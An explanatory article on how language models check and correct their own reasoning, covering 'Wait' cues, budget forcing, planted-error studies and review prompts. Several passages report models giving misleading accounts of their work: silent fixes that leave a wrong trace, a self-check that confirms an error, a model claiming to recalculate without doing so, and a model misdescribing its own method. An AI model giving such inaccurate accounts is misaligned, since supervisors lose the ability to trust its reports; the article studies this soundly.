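# Prompting and training language models to check and correct their own reasoning

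## What it means for a language model to reflect and correct itself

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, solves a problem by writing out steps, some of which are wrong. Reflection means going back over reasoning already in the text, whether or not it contains a mistake. Self-correction is narrower and means that the model replaces a wrong step or answer of its own with a right one, without outside feedback. Inserting a word as short as "Wait" into the text can trigger either one, and some kinds of training produce models that do it unprompted. Researchers have studied this mostly on mathematics problems, where a script can check the answer, and mostly with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

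### One token after another

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, written $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The given tokens, $x_1, \dots, x_t$, include any that the model itself has written.

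Suppose a model is calculating how many pencils are in 17 boxes of 24 and writes "17 × 24 = 398". The correct product is 408; 398 comes from losing a ten when adding 340 and 68. In ordinary generation, the model can't go back and delete the 398. It is also likely to use 398 in the next line, because in the text models learn from, the line after a calculation nearly always uses its result. The model can recover only by writing more text.

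Chatbots in 2023 sometimes built on an early mistake even when they had the knowledge to recognize it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) presents questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with a further false claim. When asked separately, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%.

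In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's earlier errors affect its later accuracy. The task was very easy. The model kept a running total of numbers that it looked up in a list. The researchers rewrote its earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and accuracy at the hundredth turn fell as that share rose. This happened in larger models too. They attribute the decline to training, which teaches models to produce the most likely continuation of a text. When the text is full of errors, the most likely continuation contains more errors. Models that reasoned at length before each answer were largely unaffected.

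That immunity looks less complete on harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem and a wrong draft solution, and told them to verify the draft before solving. On ten hard problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 51.9% to 17.5% with one wrong draft in the prompt, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.75%. The open-weight models still did much worse on most tasks when told outright that the draft was wrong. The two results may well be compatible, because a model keeping a running total can look up each number afresh, whereas a wrong plan for a competition problem gives it a whole approach to follow.

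Being normally good at a problem also doesn't help a small model much once the conversation contains wrong answers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how reliably models solve a problem from a clean start and after earlier wrong answers. For Gemma 2 9B, with ten wrong answers already in the conversation, the rank correlation between the two was −0.008, effectively zero. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested on different problems and with only two wrong answers, the correlation was 0.73.

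### Traces, answers and the word "Wait"

A model's reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text it writes before its final answer. Reasoning models separate the trace from the answer with special markers at the start and end of the trace. For example, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a simple template to prompt the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. A mistake can therefore be in the trace, the answer or both, and a correction can appear in one without the other.

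*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes traces from these models as a series of chunks that each reach an intermediate answer, with words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively" between them. The models often keep checking after they have a result.

When the model writes "Wait" by itself, the word is a reflection marker. When a person or a piece of software inserts it, the word is a cue, which some papers call a trigger. Budget forcing, for instance, stops the model from ending its reasoning trace and adds a cue instead. The two look identical in the text, but a marker comes from the model's own computation and might reflect some uncertainty in it. A cue carries no information about whether anything is wrong, since the software adds it whether or not the answer is correct.

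### The stages of training

In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, papers, code and other text. Mid-training continues in the same way on a smaller, more specialised mix. The term "mid-training" has no standard meaning, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as a phase between pre-training and post-training that blends material such as code, mathematics and instructions into general text. It is shorter than pre-training and typically longer than the fine-tuning that follows.

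In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and settings for every training stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training used 100 billion, and a further 50 or 100 billion taught the models to handle long documents. The mid-training mix already contained reasoning traces, some of which the team generated with OpenAI models for tasks designed to exercise skills such as backtracking and evaluation. In a matched comparison on an intermediate version of the mix, including traces and instruction data raised the average mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. So even a base model, which has not yet had dedicated instruction or reasoning training, may have been trained on a good deal of self-checking text.

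Fine-tuning on traces is the next step. The model learns to imitate written reasoning, often the output of a stronger model. DeepSeek made its smaller R1 models this way, from traces by the full-sized one. (Olmo 3 adds a round of preference tuning at this point, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses.)

The last approach is reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The model attempts problems, a program tests each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. DeepSeek's method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same question and makes each one more or less likely according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations. Suppose four of 16 attempts at the pencil problem reach the correct answer, 408, and a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and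 a wrong one 0. Each of the four then gets a weight of about +1.7, and each of the other twelve about −0.6. The weight applies to the whole attempt, and the checking isn't scored separately, so training reinforces a "Wait" that led to the right answer along with any "Wait" in the same attempt that contributed nothing.

DeepSeek-AI also applied this stage directly to a base model without first fine-tuning it on traces, an approach researchers now call zero-RL. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-AI also reported an "aha moment" in training, when the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often.

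### Four ways to go on from 398

In the pencil example, the trace has reached "17 × 24 = 398", and the software adds "Wait,". The continuations below are invented, but each illustrates something models do.

| Text after "Wait," | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. That makes 408, not 398." | 408 | The model named the error and fixed it |
| "the question only asks for the total." | 408 | Silent fix |
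| "let me verify. 7 × 4 = 28, so the product must end in 8, and it does." | 398 | A check that confirmed the error |
| "I should give the units as well." | 398 pencils | No check |

When most people hear that a model corrects itself, they picture it identifying a mistake in words and then fixing it. Identifying the mistake in words is called explicit reflection.

Silent corrections are harder to classify. Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) defines implicit reflection as reaching the right answer despite being given faulty reasoning, without mentioning the fault. This definition is broad because it infers reflection from the answer alone, so it also includes a model that ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem from scratch, or one that had memorised the answer.

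Some evidence suggests that silent and named recoveries are different processes. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed one number in reasoning traces by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B and classified the continuations by hand. All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. In GPT-4, the larger error led to more named recoveries and fewer silent ones. In the other two models, most of the additional recoveries were silent.

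The check in the third row is a real check, and every statement in it is true. The product does end in 8, but so does 398, so the check misses an error of exactly ten. This is reflection without correction, which can also happen when a model notices an error but doesn't fix it. Essential AI tested partly trained models on their own wrong answers to code-reasoning questions and found that they began to point out errors earlier in pre-training than they learned to fix them.

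In the continuation with no check, the cue only lengthens the text. Models can fail to correct errors much more obvious than 398. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), the model's turn contains the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, and with no cue added, the model ends its turn there.

### Whose error is it?

The table doesn't show whether the 398 is the model's own mistake or a planted error, one that experimenters put into the trace to see what the model does next. Tsui points out that when a model doesn't correct its own mistake, it may lack the knowledge to do so. If experimenters choose the mistake, they can establish separately that the model has that knowledge.

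A model can correct its answer without correcting its written reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in reasoning traces for school word problems. DeepSeek's smaller R1 models gave the right answer after a still-faulty trace in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected the trace in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, corrected the trace in 42.7% of cases. With no planted errors, silent recoveries made up at most 1.9% of results. That figure understates how often models recover because it counts all problems, including the majority where the trace ended correctly. Among traces that ended wrong, the model with the 1.9% figure recovered about one time in nine, still well below 55%.

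*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search for silent fixes in natural traces that found none, except where the model had probably seen the question in training. Silent fixes of planted errors are well documented, but there is little evidence so far that models silently fix their own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in training. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, they trained models to recognise and correct planted errors, but the skill carried over poorly to errors the models made themselves. Often a model caught its mistake and then repeated it, an outcome not included in the pencil table.

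### What a supervisor needs to know

Someone supervising a model can easily check the final answer and count words like "Wait". The final answer only distinguishes continuations that end in 408 from those that end in 398. The count is the same for all four continuations because each starts with the cue.

Yet VentureBeat described traces as an essential debugging tool, which developers use to find where the logic of a wrong answer failed. It also reported that users called it a "massive regression" when Google hid the raw traces of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers can check a correction that the trace states, but if the model corrects itself silently, the trace still contains 398 and they are studying a calculation that cannot have produced the answer. Written accounts of arithmetic can mislead even when the model has made no mistake. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*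 (2025), Claude adds 36 and 59 by working out the rough size and the last digit in parallel, but when asked how it did so, it describes carrying the 1.

The check does the most damage when it confirms the wrong answer, 398. A supervisor who takes the words "let me verify" as a sign of care will then trust that answer more than if the model had never checked it.

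## Choosing the wording of the cue

After "17 × 24 = 398", the software could add "Wait,", "Alternatively," or "Wait, I made a mistake". These cues differ mainly in how much they imply about the text before them. "Wait," leaves open whether anything is wrong, while "Wait, I made a mistake" says there is an error, even when the software adds it after the correct answer, 408.

| Kind of cue | Example | Intended effect |
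|---|---|---|
| No cue (the control) | – | Shows how often the model recovers anyway |
| Bare interruption | "Wait", "Hmm" | Keeps the model from simply carrying on |
| Contrast | "But", "Alternatively" | Turns it towards another method or result |
| Stated error | "Wait, I made a mistake" | Makes it look for an error and replace it |
| Instruction to reconsider | "Check", "let me think again" | Sends it back over its steps |
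| Review request in a new turn | "Are you sure?" | Produces a second answer after the first is complete |
| Opening word | "Okay" | Starts a reasoning trace, in which the model may check itself |

Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) write in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* that researchers have mostly chosen among these cues by intuition. They list the cues from six earlier papers. All six papers include "wait", and four include "alternatively".

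The control matters because models also recover from errors without a cue, so a cue's effect is only the improvement over that baseline. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are not reasoning models, recovered from planted errors in the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark about as often as the reasoning model QwQ 32B Preview. Some of their corrections began with "Wait a minute".

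### What "Wait," adds

Essential AI tested the cue "Wait," in detail in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, using 40 checkpoints, or saved versions, from the pre-training of OLMo-2. The checkpoints had 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters and had been trained on 38 billion to 6 trillion tokens.

The researchers tested each checkpoint on six sets of problems. Every prompt included a wrong solution and ended with "Wait,". Two sets were school word problems (GSM8K and a cleaned-up version, GSM8K-Platinum), two were code-reasoning problems, one was trivia and one was a mix of puzzles. To plant errors in the word problems, the researchers had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite each correct solution as a short program, alter the program and translate it back into prose. The alteration might, for example, change the last calculation or leave out the first. For self-made errors, they used a checkpoint's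 own wrong solutions, but only on questions that every checkpoint of the same size had failed.

The models recovered from planted errors at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset, and from their own errors in 154. These totals are weak evidence of how reliable the models were, because a single recovery was enough to count a combination and GSM8K-Platinum alone has 8,223 altered solutions. The two totals also aren't quite comparable, since the sets of the models' own errors were usually much smaller (one had only 41 questions) and contained only questions the models found hard.

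The correlations with pre-training compute are more informative. Essential AI estimated compute as $6nt$, where $n$ is the number of parameters and $t$ the number of training tokens, and correlated the logarithm of compute with the results on each dataset. The ranges below cover the six datasets.

| Correlation of log compute with | Planted errors | Models' own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 to 0.84 | 0.09 to 0.69 |
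| Share of outputs that name an error | 0.49 to 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.88 |
| Share of problems solved without naming one | −0.16 to 0.62 | −0.11 to 0.53 |

For planted errors, the average correlation with accuracy was 0.76, and most of the improvement came from solutions that named the error. Trivia was the exception, presumably because a model can recall the right answer. When the errors were their own, the models became steadily more likely to write that something was wrong, but their accuracy improved less consistently. Checkpoints with more training are also better at school mathematics in general, which would raise accuracy somewhat even if their checking hadn't improved. Six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, showed the same rise with size.

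Essential AI also added "Wait," twice and counted the words each 32-billion-parameter checkpoint needed to solve a given number of problems. Later checkpoints needed fewer words.

Another of its measurements suggests why a model needs a cue at all. The researchers compared how predictable two endings to a faulty solution were for each checkpoint: the wrong answer that followed from it, and the right answer, which contradicted it. The wrong answer was consistently more predictable. The gap narrowed over pre-training and nearly closed at some of the largest checkpoints, but never reversed.

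### Between silence and "I made a mistake"

To isolate the effect of "Wait,", Essential AI ran the planted errors from GSM8K-Platinum in three ways. Condition A had no cue, condition B had "Wait, I made a mistake", and the third had "Wait,". Accuracy with "Wait," fell between the other two, and a weighted average of them described it well:

$$\mathrm{acc}(\text{Wait}) = e \times \mathrm{acc}(B) + (1 - e) \times \mathrm{i\_acc}(A)$$

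Here $\mathrm{acc}(\text{Wait})$ is the share of problems the model solves after "Wait,", and $\mathrm{acc}(B)$ is the share it solves after "Wait, I made a mistake". The term $e$ is the share of its outputs after "Wait," that name an error, whether or not the final answer is right. The term $\mathrm{i\_acc}(A)$ is its implicit accuracy with no cue, the share of problems it solves without mentioning an error.

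In a hypothetical example, a model names an error in 60% of its outputs after "Wait,", so $e = 0.6$. It solves 70% of problems after stating an error and silently solves 20% with no cue. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50.

On this account, if "Wait," leads the model to name an error, the model does as well as if the prompt had announced one. Otherwise, the cue has no effect. The benefit therefore depends on $e$, which rose with pre-training. The invented model's accuracy would be 0.60 if it named an error in 80% of its outputs and 0.70 if it always did.

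Essential AI takes this as evidence that naming the error causes the recovery. That is plausible, but a formula fitted to the results can't establish it. The model's behaviour determines which problems fall into each group, and an error that is easy to name may also be easy to fix.

### How much the meaning of the word matters

Chang and colleagues compared single-word cues in two small models, using Essential AI's altered GSM8K solutions. The cues included several of the kinds described above, as well as meaningless symbols and words used to prompt an immediate answer.

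| Text added after the faulty solution | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| "Alternatively" | 47.0% | 68.4% |
| "Wait" | 36.0% | 58.7% |
| "Check" | 36.3% | 53.7% |
| "#" | 28.1% | 32.7% |
| "%" | 27.8% | 42.8% |
| An end-of-text marker | 32.8% | 25.2% |
| "Answer" | 3.7% | 15.7% |

The contrast word scored about ten points higher than "Wait" in both models. "Wait" scored only three points higher than an end-of-text marker in Qwen, but the gap was much larger in Gemma.

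Chang and colleagues then searched the models' vocabularies for words that produced internal activations similar to those of the three reflective cues. In Gemma they found "Oops", which reached 70.3%. In Qwen they found "However", which reached 45.0%, and "Then", which reached 46.2%. "Then" expresses no doubt, yet it did nearly as well as "Alternatively" and clearly better than "Wait".

A good part of the benefit may come from getting the model to write more steps, regardless of what the cue word means. The scoring also favoured longer outputs, because it counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. A model that writes several more calculations has several chances to produce that number, while a model cued with "Answer" usually has one.

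A few words inside the trace can help a model correct itself more than an instruction can. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted entire wrong lines of reasoning into the traces of DeepSeek's smaller R1 models. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text raised accuracy substantially, while an instruction to look for mistakes barely helped. Even with the cue, the models were far less accurate than when they solved the problems from scratch.

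### "Okay" as a switch

The word "Okay" can lead a model to check its reasoning many times, even though it isn't an instruction to check. Reasoning models from DeepSeek and Qwen typically begin their traces with "Okay" or "Alright". Qwen3-8B also has a mode without reasoning, in which an empty trace in the prompt makes the model go straight to its answer. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added "Okay" after the empty trace. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 83.2% to 92.3%, close to the 94.6% of the full reasoning mode, and the number of times the model wrote "wait" rose from 2,082 to 33,724.

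The opener evidently has to match the one in the model's training data, and a word with a similarly mild meaning to "Okay" is not enough. When the researchers tried "We" in a similar format, Qwen3-8B scored 82.2%, slightly worse than with no reasoning at all. But "We" raised accuracy from 82.4% to 88.8% on DASD-4B-Thinking, whose traces normally start with "We need". Each model has learned that long, self-checking text follows its particular opener, so someone who moves to a new model should look at how its traces begin before choosing one.

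Mid-Think combines a signal for short output with one for long output to get reasoning of intermediate length. Its prompt contains an empty trace, then a new tag and "Okay". On MATH-500, Qwen3-14B with Mid-Think reached 92.1% with an average of 2,589 tokens, compared with 94.4% and 4,904 tokens in full reasoning mode. Cutting the reasoning off at 5,000 tokens gave nearly the same accuracy, 92.2%, but used 4,136 tokens on average.

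The researchers also used the format during reinforcement learning. Training Qwen3-8B took 46 hours with it, compared with 54 hours in the ordinary format. The model scored 71.6% on AIME problems before training, 72.4% after training with the format, and 69.8% after training in the ordinary one, so the main benefit was shorter training.

### Asking for a review in a new turn

A review request comes after the model has finished its answer. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues built Self-Refine on this idea: a model answers, criticises its answer and revises it, for several rounds. The same year, Huang and colleagues reported that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks when they had no outside feedback. Some of the published gains had depended on access to the correct answers, as Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*

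Even a very short request can make a model change its answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which ten models, tested on seven classification tasks, changed an average of 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?"

Whether such changes help depends on how often the model was right in the first place. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, splits the effect into two rates. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the review turns right, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it turns wrong. If $\mathrm{Acc}_0$ is the accuracy before the review, the change in accuracy is

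$$\Delta = (1 - \mathrm{Acc}_0) \times \text{recovery} - \mathrm{Acc}_0 \times \text{harm}$$

Reviewing its answers made Llama 3.1 70B less accurate on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The review fixed 35.0% of the wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of the right ones, but 89.3% of the answers were right to begin with, so it fixed 122 answers and spoiled 159. To break even, it could have spoiled only about 4.2% of the right answers.

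The formula also shows a limit of the tests with faulty solutions. Every solution in them is wrong, so $\mathrm{Acc}_0$ is zero and the harm term disappears. Any cue that makes a model more willing to change its answer will tend to score well on these tests, even if it would also make the model replace many correct answers with wrong ones.

Across 29 open-weight models, Zhang found that a review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. The largest gain on GSM8K, 25.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B, needs some caution because the model started at 17.4%, which is very low for school word problems. The review prompt asked it either to keep its answer or to output a replacement. It had few right answers to overturn, though it still overturned 19.1% of them.

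Results are better where the model can check an answer against explicit conditions. Stav and colleagues tested five models on satisfiability puzzles, in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Solutions to these puzzles are much easier to check than to find. A review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong.

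On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the same model changed 13.25% of all answers from right to wrong and 12.75% from wrong to right. Its accuracy fell only from 35.0% to 34.5%, even though it lost more than a third of its correct answers. Across the BBEH tasks, the gain from a review tended to be larger when two other language models rated the answers as easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65).

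Two further results fit this pattern. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), a second attempt with an added cue to reconsider corrected 50,574 wrong mathematics answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that on short factual questions, challenges with no new information made right answers wrong and did not correct wrong ones. A model can redo a calculation, but it has little to check a misremembered date against.

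### When the cue asserts an error that isn't there

The wording of a review prompt affects both how many wrong answers a model corrects and how many new errors it makes. Zhang gave 11 models five versions of a review prompt on BoolQ, starting from the same first answers each time. The neutral version told the model to double-check its answer and not to change it unless the passage clearly contradicted it. Two versions pushed the model to keep its answer, and two pushed it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one by the least. Stronger pushes to switch produced more corrections but even more new errors.

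Telling a model outright that it is wrong is even riskier, and models react to it very differently. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested this on arithmetic with some of the leading commercial models. The models had to follow two counters through many rounds and say whether one had passed a threshold. After the model answered, a user either questioned the answer or stated the opposite one, whether or not the model had been right.

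Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies without pressure and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite challenges. The large majority of the replies with calculations under these challenges ended with the correct answer. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, the model gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones.

Under the same message, Claude Haiku 4.5 instead gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. When its reply showed no calculation, it changed its answer 98% of the time. In one exchange, it had correctly followed a calculation through 54 rounds. After the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate, but it showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong value.

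These challenges came from a user, and a model may treat a false "I made a mistake" in its own trace differently. A false accusation also doesn't always do harm. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used a detector to flag suspicious steps and then told the model that the step looked wrong. With the most effective message, the model corrected only 11.8% of 178 real errors and left unchanged all 22 correct steps that the detector had flagged by mistake, so the main problem was that the model ignored the message.

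So a cue that leaves open whether there is an error is the safer default. Saying that there is an error makes sense mainly when other evidence, such as a failed test, indicates one. Wording can also be too cautious. In some arithmetic runs, Zhang prompted the model to keep its previous answer unless it could identify a concrete contradiction. OLMo-3-7B answered 533 of 1,319 GSM8K problems correctly before this review and the same 533 after it, so the review corrected none of the 786 wrong answers.

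## Adding the cue when the model is about to stop

A reasoning model ends its trace by producing a special end-of-thinking token. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) introduced budget forcing, a way to control when the trace ends. Software either blocks the token and adds a cue such as "Wait", which lengthens the trace, or inserts the token early, which shortens it. In the paper's example, a model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and is about to stop. The software adds "Wait" in place of the end-of-thinking token, and the model rereads the question, counts again and gets 3.

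### The procedure

Whoever runs the model first chooses a maximum number of cues, $C$, and a maximum number of tokens, $B$.

1. The model writes its trace until it produces the end-of-thinking token or reaches $B$ tokens.
2. If it produces the token and the software has added fewer than $C$ cues, the software deletes the token and adds "Wait".
3. The model continues from the longer text, and the process returns to step 1.
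4. After $C$ cues, the software lets the next end-of-thinking token stand, and the model writes its answer.
5. If the trace reaches $B$ tokens first, the software inserts the end-of-thinking token itself, often followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer with what it has.

Forcing a model to answer before it runs out of tokens can, by itself, greatly improve its score. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B about 4,100 tokens for each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The model scored 4.0% because it nearly always ran out of tokens before answering. When the software cut the reasoning slightly earlier and forced an answer, the score was 60.3%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

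### What access each step needs

There are two ways to block the end-of-thinking token. One is for the software to halt generation when the token appears, replace it with the cue, and send the whole text back for the model to continue. This only works if the model accepts prefilled text, where the user writes the beginning of the model's turn. The other way is to use a logits processor, a small program that changes the next-token probabilities before the software picks a token. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) describes one that substitutes "wait" once, when the end-of-thinking token is the most probable next token.

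| Kind of intervention | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Review request in a new turn | Ordinary prompt |
| Cue after an existing piece of reasoning | Prefilled text |
| Cue when the model is about to stop | Prefilled text and the raw trace, or a logits processor |
| Forced answer at a token limit | The same, or a limit built into the service |
| Cue timed by the model's uncertainty | Token probabilities, plus a way to insert the cue |
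| Specially trained cue token | Model weights and vocabulary |

Built-in limits usually cover only the last step of the procedure. For example, NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* documents a processor that counts the tokens in the trace and forces it to close at a set maximum, but has no setting for a minimum. The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running models cheaply, reports that many strong open models still lack a reliable limit that users can set for each request, so the serving software forces the trace to close. If a service hides the raw trace, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the user can't add a cue to it and send it back. The nearest substitute is to ask for a review in a new turn.

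Stating a length in the prompt needs no special access, but it works poorly. When Muennighoff and colleagues gave their model a token limit in the prompt, the model stayed within it in only two of five test runs.

### s1 and the choice of word

To build their model, s1-32B, Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and diversity. A Gemini model wrote a reasoning trace for each. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these traces, which took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. By their own grading, only 53.6% of the traces were correct, but they kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning.

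The model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 without added cues and 56.7% with four. Using six brought no further improvement. Four cues also raised its GPQA Diamond score from 56.6% to 58.6%, but its MATH-500 score fell from 92.6% to 92.2%.

The researchers also compared cue words. In each case they blocked the end-of-thinking token twice.

| Text added | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
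| Token not blocked | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

They concluded that "Wait" generally works best. But its lead on AIME 2024 was one problem out of 30, and it tied with "Hmm" on the other two tests. Elsewhere, they compared two training sets that also produced AIME scores of 53.3% and 50.0%, and reported a 95% confidence interval of −13.3 to +20.0 points for the difference. The interval for two cue words might be narrower, since the same model continues the same trace, but a one-problem difference isn't enough to rank them.

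Even repeated runs of the same model can differ by that much. Muennighoff and colleagues found that scores could change significantly between runs even when they used the same random seed and the model always chose the most probable token. Small numerical differences in the computation occasionally changed one token after thousands of identical ones, and the two traces then ended in different answers.

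The table gives better evidence that some word is needed. With the token blocked and nothing added, the model correctly answered 14 fewer of the 500 MATH-500 problems and 9 fewer of the 198 GPQA questions than it did with "Wait" added.

### Does "Wait" cause the rising curve?

Muennighoff and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of thinking tokens. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that most of the rise comes from cutting traces short. At the lowest token limits, the software stops the model after perhaps 500 or 1,000 tokens, and many answers are premature. Wu found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models that had not been trained on long reasoning traces.

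The s1 team's summary measure doesn't separate the two effects. Suppose $n$ test runs, in order of length, use $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_n$ thinking tokens and reach accuracies $p_1, \dots, p_n$. The measure is the average slope over all pairs of runs:

$$\text{average slope} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{p_j - p_i}{t_j - t_i}$$

Suppose a hypothetical model scores 20% when cut off at 2,000 tokens, 50% when it stops by itself at 6,000, and still 50% when cues extend its reasoning to 8,000. The slopes between each pair of results are 7.5, 5 and 0 percentage points per thousand tokens, which average about 4.2. The measure is positive even though the cues didn't raise the score.

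Wu also used the published outputs of s1-32B to examine what happened after each cue. Accuracy rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth. The score was the same with one cue as with two, but after the second cue the model failed a problem it had previously solved and solved another it had previously failed.

In four other models, the first cue left between 70% and 98.9% of answers unchanged. Three of these models scored slightly higher after two cues, with the largest gain from 15.6% to 18.9%. The fourth, the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's smaller R1-distilled models, stayed at 77.8%.

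Several points can be made in s1's defence. Wu's main test was also AIME 2024, so the rises and falls come from one or two problems, as did s1's original gain. Wu tested the four other models through an API, sending the whole conversation back after each response, which is closer to asking the model for a review than to blocking an end-of-thinking token. Keeping an answer is also not a failure if the answer was right, as most of the R1-distilled model's answers were.

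The s1 team later tested the model on AIME 2025, which took place after its release. The score rose from 26.7% without a cue to 30.0%, 33.3% and 36.7% with one, two and four cues, a total gain of three problems. This is some of the best evidence for the method. But for s1.1, a stronger version trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, one or two cues made no difference on either year's AIME, though its GPQA score rose from 60.6% to 63.6%. It is reasonable to conclude that the cues helped the original model slightly, but the evidence that accuracy keeps rising with more cues is much weaker.

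### Other models and other tasks

In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, a blog post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul revisited budget forcing across model families, in models without reasoning training, and with other keywords. They found that it helped in only some cases.

Budget forcing seems to work badly when used heavily on models that already check themselves. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports a test on R1-distilled models, with up to 20 cues added and 128 attempts sampled per problem. Budget forcing did worse than ordinary generation in almost all cases, on mathematics, science and code. The suggested explanation is that these models already backtrack, so the cue pushes them to second-guess sound reasoning.

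Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether models trained with reinforcement learning would gain more from the cue. One such model gained little. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per attempt. After training, the model rarely used much more than that, even when allowed 64,000 tokens. With the larger limit, it scored 30.2 points lower on AIME than the original model. Adding "Wait" up to four times made its traces roughly 2,600 tokens longer but left its AIME accuracy unchanged. Its scores rose by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The training apparently changed how the model reasoned as well as when it stopped.

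In *SkillFactory* (2025), the gain from budget forcing also depended on how the model had been trained. On Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, budget forcing added 5.3 points for a model trained to mark its attempts and reflections with tags, 4.7 for one trained on R1 traces and 1.2 for one trained only with reinforcement learning. Part of the gain came from the added text breaking loops in which models had been repeating the same thought.

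Results outside mathematics are less encouraging. In *Reasoning Cache* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved modestly on mathematics but got worse on FrontierScience, a science benchmark. In the translation experiments, adding even a single "wait" consistently lowered quality. Translation involves no calculation to recheck, so the model may just be replacing good phrasing with worse.

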